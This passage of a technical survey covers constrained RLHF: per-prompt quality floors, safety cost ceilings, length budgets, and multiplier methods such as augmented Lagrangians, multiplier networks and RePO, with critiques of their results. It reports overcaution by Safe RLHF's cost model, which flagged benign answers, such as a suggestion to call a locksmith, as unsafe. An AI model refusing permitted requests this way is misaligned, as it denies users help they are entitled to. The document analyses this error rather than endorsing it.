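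A higher quantile sets a stricter standard. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to predict such quantiles without drawing new samples for every prompt. The team generated 64 answers to each training prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the answers' scores. The predicted 75th percentile is the mean plus about 0.7 standard deviations.

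The formula assumes the scores on each prompt follow a normal distribution. On prompt B, the reference policy's answers score either 0.1 or 0.7, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The formula gives 0.61 for the 75th percentile, but the true value is 0.7. A floor of 0.61 on expected quality would allow the showy answer 15% of the time, while a floor of 0.7 would rule it out.

### A scale with a fixed zero

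Annotators can also judge whether an answer is acceptable in itself. For Safe RLHF, they checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model C on these labels together with the comparisons. If y_w is the more harmful answer of a pair and y_l the less harmful one, the loss is

−log σ( C(y_w) − C(y_l) ) − log σ( s_w C(y_w) ) − log σ( s_l C(y_l) )

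where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Each label works like a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border of safety and costs zero. Adding f(x) to the costs leaves the first term unchanged but alters the other two, so the shift is no longer free.

The labels fix the zero point best on prompts with both safe and unsafe answers, because a large shift of the costs in either direction would give some answers the wrong sign. If every answer to a prompt is safe, lowering all the costs together always reduces the loss, so the labels determine the sign of the costs but not their size. In the third round of Safe RLHF, only 11% of the pairs combined a safe answer with an unsafe one. A ceiling of zero therefore has a clearer meaning than the ceiling of −3 used in the later rounds. Even the sign is not fully reliable. On test data, it matched the human label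 for 96% of answers in the first round, but for only 85% and 86% in the next two.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because K answers to a prompt have K labels but form K(K−1)/2 pairs. A safe answer that is repeatedly ranked below an even safer one might therefore end up with a positive cost. In the paper's toy calculation, the safer answer has a cost of −0.9, and five answers are enough to raise the other answer's cost to about 0.1.

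I don't think this calculation fits the loss above, because it counts each label only once. In that loss every comparison includes the labels of both its answers, so an answer that appears in ten comparisons has its label counted ten times. If the safer answer's cost is fixed at C₁ = −0.9, the best cost C₂ for the other one satisfies

σ( C₁ − C₂ ) = σ( C₂ )

which gives C₂ = C₁/2 = −0.45, however many comparisons there are. The answer stays on the safe side.

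The paper replaces the cost model with a classifier, training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons between answers. The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1. If that number is a well-calibrated probability of harm, a ceiling of 0.05 means the same thing on every prompt.

The team then scored a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. The classifier marked 786 of them as safe, and human experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The experts therefore agreed with about 91% of each model's safe labels, but the cost model missed at least 628 safe answers. In one of the paper's examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model rates advice to call a locksmith as unsafe.

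The paper attributes such errors to alarming keywords, but a badly placed zero on unfamiliar prompts could produce similar errors. The 1,000 prompts came from the team's own collection, which may favour its classifier. However, the gap also appeared on XSTest, an outside set of 450 prompts, some harmful and others innocent but harmful-sounding. On Safe RLHF's answers to these, the classifier scored 0.91, human judges 0.89 and the cost model 0.07.

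Dai and colleagues had earlier tried a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, but it improved harmlessness much less than their cost model did. Comparisons can distinguish between two unsafe answers, which a yes-or-no label cannot do. Labels may therefore be more useful for locating the limit, while comparisons may be more useful for working out how to reach it. The classifier also depends on a strict definition of safety, since the annotators labelled anything that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the person asking intended.

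### A limit stated by the user

Length doesn't need a learned scale, because 500 tokens are 500 tokens on any prompt. The user can therefore state the limit directly. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model on mathematics questions that ended with an instruction to think for n tokens, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The limit is then part of the prompt x. For an answer of length L, the reward was

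1{correct} − 0.0003 |n − L|

so missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, and missing it by about 3,300 cancels the credit for a correct answer. A second version treats n as a maximum:

1{correct} · clip( 0.0003(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1 )

where clip raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. A correct answer scores 0.5 if it uses exactly the budget, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 longer. A wrong answer always scores zero. In both versions the weight on length is fixed, and no multiplier rises when the model breaks the limit.

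The exact version, trained from DeepScaleR-1.5B, produced answers whose average length on mathematics tests was within about 3% of the requested length. In this average, answers that were too long offset answers that were too short. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%, and 500 more training steps reduced it to 10%. Length control was worse on other subjects. On general-knowledge questions, the average length was off by 41%, or 24% after the extra training.

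The exact version was within about 1% of the accuracy of the same model trained with a 4,000-token window and no length control, and the maximum version matched that model. The maximum version often did better than the exact one with as few as half the tokens, because the exact version uses its full budget even on easy questions. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a later model trained with the same two rewards, but with only five possible budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, to speed up learning.

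A user knows how long they are willing to wait, but seldom how many tokens a problem needs.

### A budget that follows from difficulty

A budget can instead depend on how often the model solves the question. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, exchange the roles of length and quality. For each question x, their method, performance-aware length updating (PALU), looks for the shortest budget at which the model is still correct often enough:

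minimise L subject to R(x, L) ≥ C

where R(x, L) is the probability of a correct answer when generation stops after L tokens. The threshold C is 0.8 for every question, but L varies. This contrasts with Liu and colleagues' LACONIC, which has one average budget for all questions.

The Lagrangian is L + λ( C − R(x, L) ). Following it exactly would require a multiplier for each question and an estimate of how much accuracy an extra token buys. PALU makes three approximations:

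- It takes the pass rate from the answers sampled in the previous pass through the training data, which saves generating new ones.
- It replaces the multiplier with a switch. If the pass rate is at least C, the budget shrinks, and otherwise it returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens.
- It sets the size of each cut from the lengths of the correct answers. In the main experiment the cut is the longest correct length minus the median.

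Suppose seven of eight answers to a question are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 3,500, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens. The cut is 6,000 − 3,500 = 2,500. If the budget was 6,000, it falls to 3,500, which is enough for only four of the seven. Unless training shortens the answers, the pass rate drops to 50% and the budget returns to 16,000. The threshold determines when the cuts stop but doesn't guarantee 80% accuracy on any question.

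Gao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 12,000 mathematics questions and compared the result with other methods for shortening answers, including the maximum version of L1. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.1% (5,534) | 28.5% (16,590) | 48.6% (10,280) |
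| L1, maximum version | 83.5% (3,337) | 21.7% (4,093) | 48.5% (3,215) |
| PALU | 85.3% (1,502) | 40.0% (7,132) | 56.2% (3,537) |

The two trained models' answers had similar average lengths, but PALU's model used 4.7 times as many tokens on AIME as on the easier MATH questions, while L1 used 1.2 times as many. Some of this difference comes from training, which limited L1's answers to 4,000 tokens and PALU's to 16,000. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained for correctness alone, so PALU's gain of 7.6 percentage points may come more from reinforcement learning than from the budgets. On one of the five tests, Minerva, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 24.2%.

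Another experiment gives better evidence for adaptive budgets. On science and engineering questions, the untrained model's answers already averaged about 6,500 tokens. Two methods with a fixed target of 8,000 tokens barely shortened these answers, while PALU kept shortening them.

PALU's budgets exist only for training questions. At test time the model could use up to 32,000 tokens on any question, so its short answers reflect a learned habit. Gao and colleagues do not claim that this habit carries over to subjects outside the training data.

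### Three difficult cases

The next table applies each kind of limit to an easy prompt, a prompt that the reference policy always answers badly, and a request for help with a crime.

| Source of the limit | Easy prompt | Reference policy always fails | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's mean quality | Floor close to the best possible answer | Another bad answer meets the floor | A refusal may fall below the floor |
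| Fixed cut-off | Nearly any answer passes | Perhaps no answer passes | A refusal passes a safety limit but may fail a quality floor |
| User's token budget | An exact budget wastes tokens, a maximum need not | The budget may be too short for a solution | The budget has no bearing on safety |
| Budget from the pass rate | Budget shrinks | Budget stays at the maximum | There is no correct answer to check |

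When the reference policy always fails on a prompt, a relative floor is too low and a fixed one may be impossible to meet. Sampling many answers helps only if some are good. Otherwise, the developer still doesn't know whether a better answer is unattainable or just rare. PALU leaves such a question its full budget, which avoids making the problem worse. But if all eight sampled answers are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

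Harmful requests are a problem for any floor on helpfulness, because a refusal is safe but unhelpful. Suppose that detailed criminal advice scores 0.8 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 0.2. If the reference policy complies half the time, its mean score is 0.5, and a floor at that mean forces the trained policy to comply at least half the time. A fixed floor of 0.5 has the same effect.

Lowering b(x) to 0.2 on such prompts allows the policy to refuse, but a separate safety limit then has to rule out the harmful advice. The developer also has to recognise harmful requests in advance, or else use a quality score that treats refusal as the right answer to them. The safety limit should not be set relative to a reference policy that complies half the time, because without a margin the trained policy could also comply half the time. Users can't set the limit either, because those who want harmful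 answers would choose a loose one.

### Sampling error in the limit

A floor based on the reference policy is estimated from a limited number of answers. Suppose the intended floor on prompt B is the reference mean plus 0.15, or 0.55. The reference policy's scores on that prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the mean score of eight answers has a standard error of 0.3/√8 = 0.106. With 64 answers, the standard error is 0.0375.

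When the limit binds, a policy that exactly meets the estimated floor has a quality that differs from the intended floor by the full error. On B, an estimate that is 0.1 too low gives a true quality of 0.45, and the violation does not show up in training. If errors in both directions are equally likely, about half the prompts with binding limits end up below their intended floors.

The errors also reduce the objective J. On prompt B, a floor that is 0.1 too high lowers J by 0.61, but a floor that is 0.1 too low raises it by only 0.45. The loss exceeds the gain because raising the floor lowers J more when the floor is already higher. If the estimated floor is more than 0.15 too high, no policy can meet it.

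These errors barely affect an average limit, because they largely cancel. If the errors are independent and each is about 0.106, the error in the average floor over 10,000 prompts is about 0.001. Errors in per-prompt limits don't cancel, since each limit applies separately. A developer can raise each floor by a safety margin, such as 1.64 standard errors, but about 5% of the estimates, or 500 of 10,000, will still fall below the intended level. With 64 answers, this margin raises the floor on B by 0.06, which lowers the achievable reward.

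PALU's switch has the same problem. Gao and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, so a pass rate of at least 0.8 means seven or eight correct. A question the model solves 90% of the time fails this test in 19% of such sets of eight, and PALU then restores its full budget unnecessarily. A question the model solves only 70% of the time passes in 26% of sets, and PALU then cuts its budget even though the model's accuracy is below the threshold.

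## Methods that enforce a limit on every prompt

When every prompt has a quality floor, training has to enforce thousands of limits at once. The formula that gave each prompt's multiplier in the two-prompt example requires the quality and probability of every possible answer, which nobody has for a real prompt. Developers can instead store a multiplier for each training example and adjust it during training, train a second network to predict the multipliers, replace them with one large penalty on violations, or solve for the multiplier when the model answers.

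### One multiplier per training example

Hounie and colleagues take the most direct route and store a number λ_i ≥ 0 for each training example i. Let v_i be the example's shortfall, meaning its floor minus its quality, so that a positive value is a violation. An ordinary Lagrangian would add λ_i v_i to the training loss. They use an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds

α max( 0, v_i + λ_i/(2α) )² − λ_i²/(4α)

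where α > 0 is a constant. As long as the example does not exceed its floor by more than λ_i/(2α), multiplying out the square gives λ_i v_i + αv_i², which is the ordinary term plus a quadratic penalty. Beyond that point the expression is constant, so extra quality earns nothing.

Differentiating it gives the weight that training puts on the example's quality:

w_i = max( 0, λ_i + 2αv_i )

With α = 10 and λ_i = 3, the weight is 5 for a shortfall of 0.1, 1 for a surplus of 0.1, and 0 for a surplus of 0.15 or more. This weight rises as soon as there is a shortfall, whereas an ordinary multiplier doesn't rise until its next update.

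For each batch, the algorithm computes the shortfalls, updates the multipliers of the examples in that batch, and takes one gradient step on the network. The update is

λ_i,new = λ_i + η max( v_i, −λ_i/(2α) )

and it keeps the multiplier from going negative if the step size η is at most 2α.

The quadratic term alone could not enforce the floor, because its weight shrinks to zero as the shortfall does. For example, prompt B has a floor of 0.55. With β = 1 and α = 10, and assuming that training finds the best policy before each update, the quadratic penalty brings quality only to 0.389 when the multiplier λ is 0. Three updates with η = 20 then raise quality to 0.492, 0.527 and 0.541, as λ climbs towards its correct value of 5.16.

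The quadratic term also determines the policy in cases where the right multiplier alone does not. At the tie on prompt B, with β = 0 and a multiplier of 3.33, the augmented Lagrangian penalises any deviation above or below the floor by αv², so it selects the mixture with exactly 25% showy answers.

The augmented Lagrangian can also help with non-convex problems. In the earlier example of minimising cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ 0.5, no linear penalty led to the solution at 30°. With λ = 0.577 and α = 3, the augmented Lagrangian has its minimum there. But α has to be large enough. With α = 2 and the same λ, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit.

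### Results on three tasks

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on small models, the largest being Llama-7B. They used supervised training, in which the model learns from given texts instead of sampling its own answers.

- In re-ranking, a model scores ten passages for a search query, only one of which is relevant. Training favoured short passages, and the limit required the relevant passage to outscore each of the others by a margin.
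- In tool calling, a model has to choose between calling a software tool, asking a follow-up question, admitting that it cannot help and answering directly. Training kept the model close to a reference policy, with a floor on the log-probability of the correct choice and a ceiling on that of a wrong one.
- In the safety task, training kept the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions. A standard refusal had to be likely on every harmful prompt and unlikely on every harmless one.

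Within each kind of example the threshold was constant, so only the multipliers varied from one example to the next.

Supervised training avoids a difficulty with the quadratic term because a single pass through the network gives the exact probability of a given text, and therefore the exact shortfall. In reinforcement learning, developers would have to estimate expected quality from n sampled answers, and squaring a noisy estimate adds Var(q)/n to the result on average. On prompt B with 25% showy answers, eight samples would add 0.0084, as much as a real shortfall of 0.092 would. The penalty would then discourage variety in the answers even when the policy met its floor.

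The next table compares average limits with per-example limits on test data. The tail figure is the CVaR of the constraint over the worst 5% of examples. Lower is better in every column, but the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Tail, average limit | Tail, per-example limits | Objective, average limit | Objective, per-example limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |
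| Tool calling | 18 | 9.4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In re-ranking, the smaller tail came with much better search results. The standard measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the relevant passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Per-example limits with a margin of 3 reached 0.743, and the top three passages averaged 67 tokens. A model trained only for relevance reached 0.740 with 74 tokens. None of the models with an average limit exceeded 0.638. Raising the weight of a fixed penalty from 0.1 to 10 shrank the tail from 224 to 21, but the mean reciprocal rank was still only 0.619.

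In tool calling, the per-example limits mainly made scores more even across categories. For the Llama model with one billion parameters, they raised the F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) on follow-up questions from 60 to 77, while the score for admitting inability fell from 87 to 79. The average over all categories rose from 74.8 to 78.5. CPO, an existing preference-training method without limits, had a slightly higher average of 80.1.

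On safety, the model with per-example limits refused 99.8% of held-out harmful prompts, while the starting model refused none. On ordinary instructions, the model with per-example limits had a length-corrected win rate of 45.0% against the starting model, with GPT-5.1 as judge. With an average limit strict enough to produce 100% refusals, the win rate was 41.2%. The refusal count relied on stock phrases such as "I cannot", which resemble the refusals used in training. The test on ordinary instructions would also not show whether the model had started to refuse innocent requests that sound harmful.

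### Why stricter limits seemed to cost less

In two of the three tasks, per-example limits also gave a better objective value than the average limit. With equal thresholds, however, the optimal policy under the average limit must do at least as well as the optimal one under per-example limits, because every policy that meets the limit on each example also meets it on average.

In re-ranking, the average limits required a mean margin of between 50 and 100, while the per-example limits required a margin of only 1 or 3, but on every query. Neither requirement implies the other. Large margins conflict with the preference for short passages, and raising the average margin from 50 to 100 worsened the objective from 1.7 to 40. Most of the apparent advantage of the per-example limits therefore comes from the larger margin required of the average limits. For a per-example margin of 3, the same set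 of results lists an objective of 1.3, which differs from the 8.2 in the table above but supports the same conclusion.

Tool calling is the fairest test because the thresholds selected for the two methods appear to be the same. The per-example objective was slightly worse on this task, at 7.5 against 7, as theory predicts, although the error ranges overlap. Hounie and colleagues' own figures for this task therefore don't match their statement that per-example limits gave a better objective in all three settings.

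The safety result suggests that training was imperfect. The average-limit objective of 0.38 is close to the value for the loosest threshold reported, under which the model refused only 40% of harmful prompts. A looser limit should allow a model to stay closer to its reference, but in the full results the strictest average limit produced a divergence of 0.17 and the loosest produced 0.34. An exact optimiser would not produce that ordering. Another table in the paper gives 5 ± 1 for the same strictest setting. With so much variation, the difference between 0.38 and 0.19 is little evidence of how much the limits themselves affect the objective. The figures also come from held-out data, on which the training optimum need not be the best model.

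Hounie and colleagues' explanation is that a constant multiplier over-penalises some inputs. This is correct if a developer keeps tightening the average limit until the hard examples comply, which lowered the expected reward from 1.131 to 1.065 in the two-prompt example. But over-penalising does not explain a better optimum at the same threshold.

### What the multipliers contribute

Each multiplier changes only when its example comes up, which in these experiments was about ten times. In the safety task, α was 1,000 and η was 1. If a shortfall v persisted throughout training, the multiplier would grow to 10v, while the quadratic term would contribute 2,000v to the weight, so the method was close to a plain quadratic penalty on each example. In re-ranking, with α = 1 and η = 0.1, the multiplier would grow to v and the quadratic term would contribute 2v.

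In the re-ranking task, the best tail figure without the quadratic term was 3.54, compared with 2.50 with the term and 120 under the average limit. Using a separate multiplier for each example therefore accounts for most of the improvement in the tail. The quadratic term mainly made the method less sensitive to the step size η. Without it, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.711 to 0.488 as η fell from 1 to 0.001, probably because ten such small updates leave the multipliers near zero. With it, results stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for η from 0.001 to 0.1.

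Raising α from 1 to 1,000 barely changed the mean reciprocal rank, but it lengthened the top three passages from 67 to 73 tokens on average. That is almost the length chosen by the model trained only for relevance, so the largest α enforced the margins but removed nearly all the reduction in length that training was meant to produce.

### A network that predicts the multiplier

A stored multiplier is useless for a prompt that appears only once, because it takes effect only when the prompt appears again. A network that computes λ(x) from the prompt could apply what it learned on one prompt to similar ones.

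The idea comes from robotics-style control. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, wanted a limit on expected future cost to hold from every starting state, not just on average over them. Where states vary continuously, there are infinitely many limits, so a table of multipliers is impossible. Their multiplier network λ_ξ(s), with parameters ξ, takes the state s as input. Training alternates between improving the policy with these multipliers and updating the network by

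ξ_new = ξ + η ( C(s) − d ) ∇λ_ξ(s)

where C(s) is the expected future cost from state s, d is the ceiling, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to ξ.

Such a limit cannot be met in some states. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it cannot avoid an obstacle 30 metres ahead. In such states the violation is always positive, so the multiplier keeps rising. Ma and colleagues therefore treated a multiplier above 2 as a sign that the limit could not be met in that state.

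In two simulated tasks, an agent had to collect rewards while keeping dangerous actions below 10% of the total. The table shows how many of the 100 test episodes broke this limit. The other methods all limited the average.

| Method | Point-Button: episodes over the limit | Point-Button: reward | Car-Goal: episodes over the limit | Car-Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 3 | 17.1 | 8 | 7.5 |
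| PPO-Lagrangian | 66 | 20.5 | 47 | 11.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 52 | 18.8 | 69 | 12.5 |
| CPO | 73 | 25.7 | 77 | 18.6 |

On Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian's average rate of dangerous actions was 9.8%, just within the 10% limit, but nearly half of its test episodes exceeded the limit. The multiplier network had far fewer violations but earned somewhat less reward. In three other tasks, where simulated robots had to walk below a speed limit, it also earned the highest reward. However, it used an off-policy learning algorithm, unlike the PPO and TRPO baselines, so the multipliers may not be the reason for its better results.

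Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that per-state limits allow at least as much reward as an average limit. Unless the two rewards are equal, this contradicts their preceding theorem. By that theorem, any policy that meets all the per-state limits also meets the average one, so the average limit must allow at least as much reward. The error is in a lemma stating that minimising a convex function of two variables over one of them leaves a concave function of the other. The resulting function is in fact convex, as when minimising x² + y² over y leaves x².

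### Why a multiplier network oscillates

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from oscillations, even though they update the multiplier network less often than the policy and start training it only when costs approach the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the oscillations partly to the delay that affects any multiplier and partly to the network, because an update near a hazard can raise the penalty on safe states nearby. When the policy changes, it also visits different states, and training the network on those can erase penalties still needed elsewhere.

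A gradient step on the network's parameters also changes the multiplier by the wrong amount. Suppose λ(x) = a + cz, where z is a feature of the prompt that equals 1 for A and 2 for B. If B falls short by 0.1 and the step size is 1, a stored multiplier for B would rise by 0.1. The gradient step instead raises a by 0.1 and c by 0.2, so the multiplier rises by 0.5 for B and by 0.3 for A, even though A has no shortfall.

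Their method, ALaM, first calculates the value that each multiplier should have after the update:

λ_target(x) = max( 0, λ(x) + ρv(x) )

It then takes several small steps to minimise the squared error between the network's outputs and these targets. For the policy it uses an augmented Lagrangian with ρ in place of 2α, so the target equals the weight w given earlier. If violations stay large, ρ increases by a constant factor, up to a maximum. In the linear example, fitting targets for both prompts would allow a and c to change in opposite directions, so B's multiplier could rise while A's stayed the same.

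Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution, but they assume that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, that each round finds the best policy, and that the problem is convex in the policy. The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists. Slater's condition would normally ensure this, but the practical version of ALaM limits the expected discounted number of future unsafe states to zero. No policy can go strictly below that limit, so the condition fails. With this cost, the target is also never below the current multiplier, apart from estimation errors, so the network has little opportunity to lower a penalty that has become too high.

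In their control experiments, Zhang and colleagues report better safety and reward than existing methods, with steadier training. Applying such a network to language models would be harder in that two prompts with nearly the same wording, such as a request to kill a computer process and a request to kill a person, can need very different multipliers. It would be easier, though, in that a model that gives one answer per prompt does not have to predict future costs.

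### Penalising violations only

There is a way to give every prompt its own multiplier without storing or predicting any. Charge each prompt a rectified penalty on its expected shortfall, with the same weight λ for all of them. This penalty satisfies

λ max( 0, b(x) − E_y[ q(x,y) ] ) = max over 0 ≤ μ ≤ λ of μ( b(x) − E_y[ q(x,y) ] )

because the maximum on the right sets μ to λ if there is a shortfall and to 0 if there is a surplus. Each prompt therefore has its own multiplier μ, which can take any value up to λ. If λ is at least as large as the biggest multiplier that any prompt needs, and the problem is convex, the penalised problem has the same solution as the one with per-prompt limits. This makes it an *exact penalty*.

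In the two-prompt example, any λ above 5.16 gives quality of exactly 0.55 on B and does not change the policy on A. A weight of 100 therefore gives the same policy as a weight of 6, whereas an ordinary multiplier of 100 would suppress showy answers on both prompts. This exactness depends on the penalty's corner at zero shortfall, where its slope jumps from 0 to λ. A quadratic penalty has no such corner and leaves some shortfall at any finite weight.

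The drawback is that the expectation is inside the maximum, so training needs several answers to each prompt to estimate it, and noise makes the estimated penalty too large. Peng and colleagues move the maximum inside the expectation. Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), maximises

E[ r(x,y) − λ max( 0, C(x,y) ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where C is a cost with a ceiling of zero. A single answer now gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty, but the limit has become a per-response one.

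In Peng and colleagues' example of safety compensation, the unsafe answer raises the average of max(0, C) to 2.5. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead uses max(0, E[C]), which is zero in this example.

With a KL penalty, RePO's objective does not enforce the limit exactly at any finite λ. Suppose every answer to B must have a quality of at least 0.5, which the showy answer misses by 0.4. Without the penalty (β = 0), any λ above 5 eliminates that answer. With β = 1, its odds are exp(2 − 0.4λ) to 1, so it still appears 12% of the time at λ = 10 and 0.25% of the time at λ = 20. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof that the formulation is equivalent to a strict limit, because they let λ grow without bound.

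### How RePO trains

PPO works with advantages and not with costs directly, and a cost below the average for its prompt can still be an unsafe one. RePO therefore applies the rectification by sorting the answers. Each step proceeds as follows:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The algorithm separates the answers with C ≤ 0 from those with C > 0.
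3. On safe answers it trains for reward alone. On unsafe ones it trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, divided by 1 + λ.
4. It updates the penalty weight by λ_new = min( λ + α × average of max( 0, C ), λ_max ), where α is a step size.

The average in the last step cannot be negative, so λ never decreases. In this method the model gets no extra reward for making a safe answer safer, so the value of λ stops mattering once every answer is safe. With an ordinary multiplier, being unable to lower λ would be a serious flaw, because too high a weight would keep rewarding the model for becoming safer. Even in this method, λ will rise to its cap if the cost model persistently rates some harmless answers as unsafe.

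The training step departs from the objective in two ways. The first is that RePO divides an answer's score by 1 + λ only if the answer is unsafe. Safe RLHF divides every answer's score by this amount, which leaves the balance between reward and cost unchanged. In RePO, at λ = 4, the reward on a safe answer has a weight of 1, while the cost on an unsafe answer has a weight of 0.8 instead of 4. That weight never exceeds 1, however large λ becomes, so the algorithm cannot penalise violations arbitrarily heavily relative to the reward on safe answers.

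Training uses the cost advantage only for unsafe answers. Suppose a policy gives an unsafe answer with cost 5 with probability 0.9 and a safe answer with cost −5 with probability 0.1. The expected cost is 4, so the unsafe answer's advantage is only 1. Before the division by 1 + λ, training pushes the policy away from the unsafe answer one fifth as strongly as the objective implies, because the safe answer gets no credit for avoiding the penalty. If the probabilities are reversed, the push is 1.8 times as strong as it should be. Learning may therefore be slowest on the prompts that the model answers worst.

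### RePO's results

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues. The cost model scored answers to the test prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, mostly safety prompts from other sources.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: within limit | Alpaca-7B: safe according to GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B: within limit | Llama3.2-3B: safe according to GPT-4 |
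|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Alpaca-7B, 3.9% of RePO's answers were over the limit, compared with 9.4% of Safe RLHF's. RePO raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01 relative to the starting model, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. GPT-4 preferred RePO's answers to the starting model's in 67.6% of comparisons and preferred the starting model's in 8.0%. For Safe RLHF, the figures were 50.8% and 8.7%.

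The cost model used in training also produced the 96.1% safety rate, so GPT-4's judgements are more independent evidence. GPT-4 ranked RePO first on both models but rated 28% of its Alpaca-7B answers unsafe. The gap between 96% and 72% safe does not measure the cost model's error, because the two evaluations used different prompts as well as different judges.

For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF and SACPO models released by other teams. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained models with all three methods themselves, which makes that comparison more informative. RePO's lead over Safe RLHF was larger on Llama3.2-3B.

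The RePO paper treats its comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification, which it regards as the main difference between the two methods. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rectification, because RePO also had a lower average cost (−13.85 versus −12.50 on Alpaca-7B), which alone would put more answers under the limit. Training Safe RLHF with a stricter ceiling until its average cost matched RePO's would separate the two effects.

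### Solving for the multiplier at answer time

A developer can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and find λ(x) afresh for each incoming prompt. SITAlign (2025) is a method of this kind. The simplest version of the approach samples n candidate answers from the reference policy, scores each for reward and quality, and minimises

D_x(λ) = β log( (1/n) Σ exp( (r_j + λq_j)/β ) ) − λb(x)

over λ ≥ 0, where r_j and q_j are the scores of candidate j. This is the dual function for a single prompt, with an average over the candidates in place of the average over all answers. The system then returns one candidate, chosen with probability proportional to exp( (r_j + λq_j)/β ). The search involves one number and a convex function, so it takes almost no time compared with generating the candidates.

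The multiplier λ depends on the candidates drawn. If four of the eight candidates for prompt B are showy, λ is 5.16; if six are, it is 7.00. In both cases the system returns a showy answer with probability 0.25, so expected quality is 0.55. A multiplier calibrated in advance would not adjust to the number of showy candidates.

If all eight candidates are showy, no multiplier can help. On prompt B this happens once in 256 attempts. But if the reference policy gives an acceptable answer only 5% of the time, all eight candidates will be unacceptable in 66% of attempts, and a 95% chance of at least one acceptable answer requires 59 candidates. Tuning the network is more useful on such prompts, because it can make acceptable answers more common.

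Choosing token by token requires generating fewer complete answers, but the system must predict the final reward and quality that each possible next token would lead to. These predictions are approximate, and an early error affects the rest of the answer. A system that scores complete answers can instead get the reward and quality scores for each one directly from the models.

### Comparing the approaches

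| Approach | Extra memory | New prompts | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored multipliers | One number per example and limit | The tuned model has to generalise | The quadratic term reduces sensitivity to the step size |
| Multiplier network | A second network | The network predicts a multiplier | Prone to oscillation, which ALaM aims to reduce |
| RePO | One number, plus a critic for costs | The tuned model has to generalise | The weight cannot oscillate, but it cannot fall either |
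| Solving at answer time | Several candidate answers per request | The system solves for a new multiplier | No training, but results depend on the candidates |

Memory is rarely a reason to avoid stored multipliers. A million of them take up about four megabytes, and they can stay off the GPU until their examples come up. Hounie and colleagues measured 910 seconds per pass through the re-ranking data with per-example limits and 939 with an average limit, a difference well within the variation between passes. Solving at answer time takes much more computation, because sampling eight candidates means generating about eight times as much text for every request.

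Stored multipliers and RePO's penalty act only during training, so whether a new prompt's limit is met depends on how well the trained model generalises. In one of Hounie and colleagues' experiments, which used Safe RLHF's data, per-example limits changed the model's behaviour on the training examples but hardly at all on the test examples. The researchers then switched to a larger dataset, kept only the examples whose labels all annotators agreed on, and obtained the safety results above. A multiplier network has the same problem because it adjusts the training signal, not the finished model's answers. Its predictions could still help flag risky prompts after deployment.

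The choice also depends on whether prompts repeat during training. Stored multipliers suit a fixed dataset that the model trains on several times. If each prompt appears only once, RePO's single weight is the simpler option, and it has been tested on language models, unlike the multiplier networks of Ma and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. However, RePO's weight responds to violations on any prompt, so a few prompts on which every answer breaks the limit will raise the penalty for all the others.

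## Loosening limits that cannot all be met

Other methods besides RePO also have trouble with prompts on which every answer breaks the limit. If the policy cannot meet a floor, any method that increases the penalty until the policy complies will keep increasing it. The usual remedy is to relax the limit, but researchers use "relax" in three ways.

*Lagrangian relaxation* moves a limit into the objective, weighted by a multiplier λ. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) uses the term this way for agents that must reach a required level of reward while minimising a penalty. The required level doesn't change, and with the right λ the policy still meets it.

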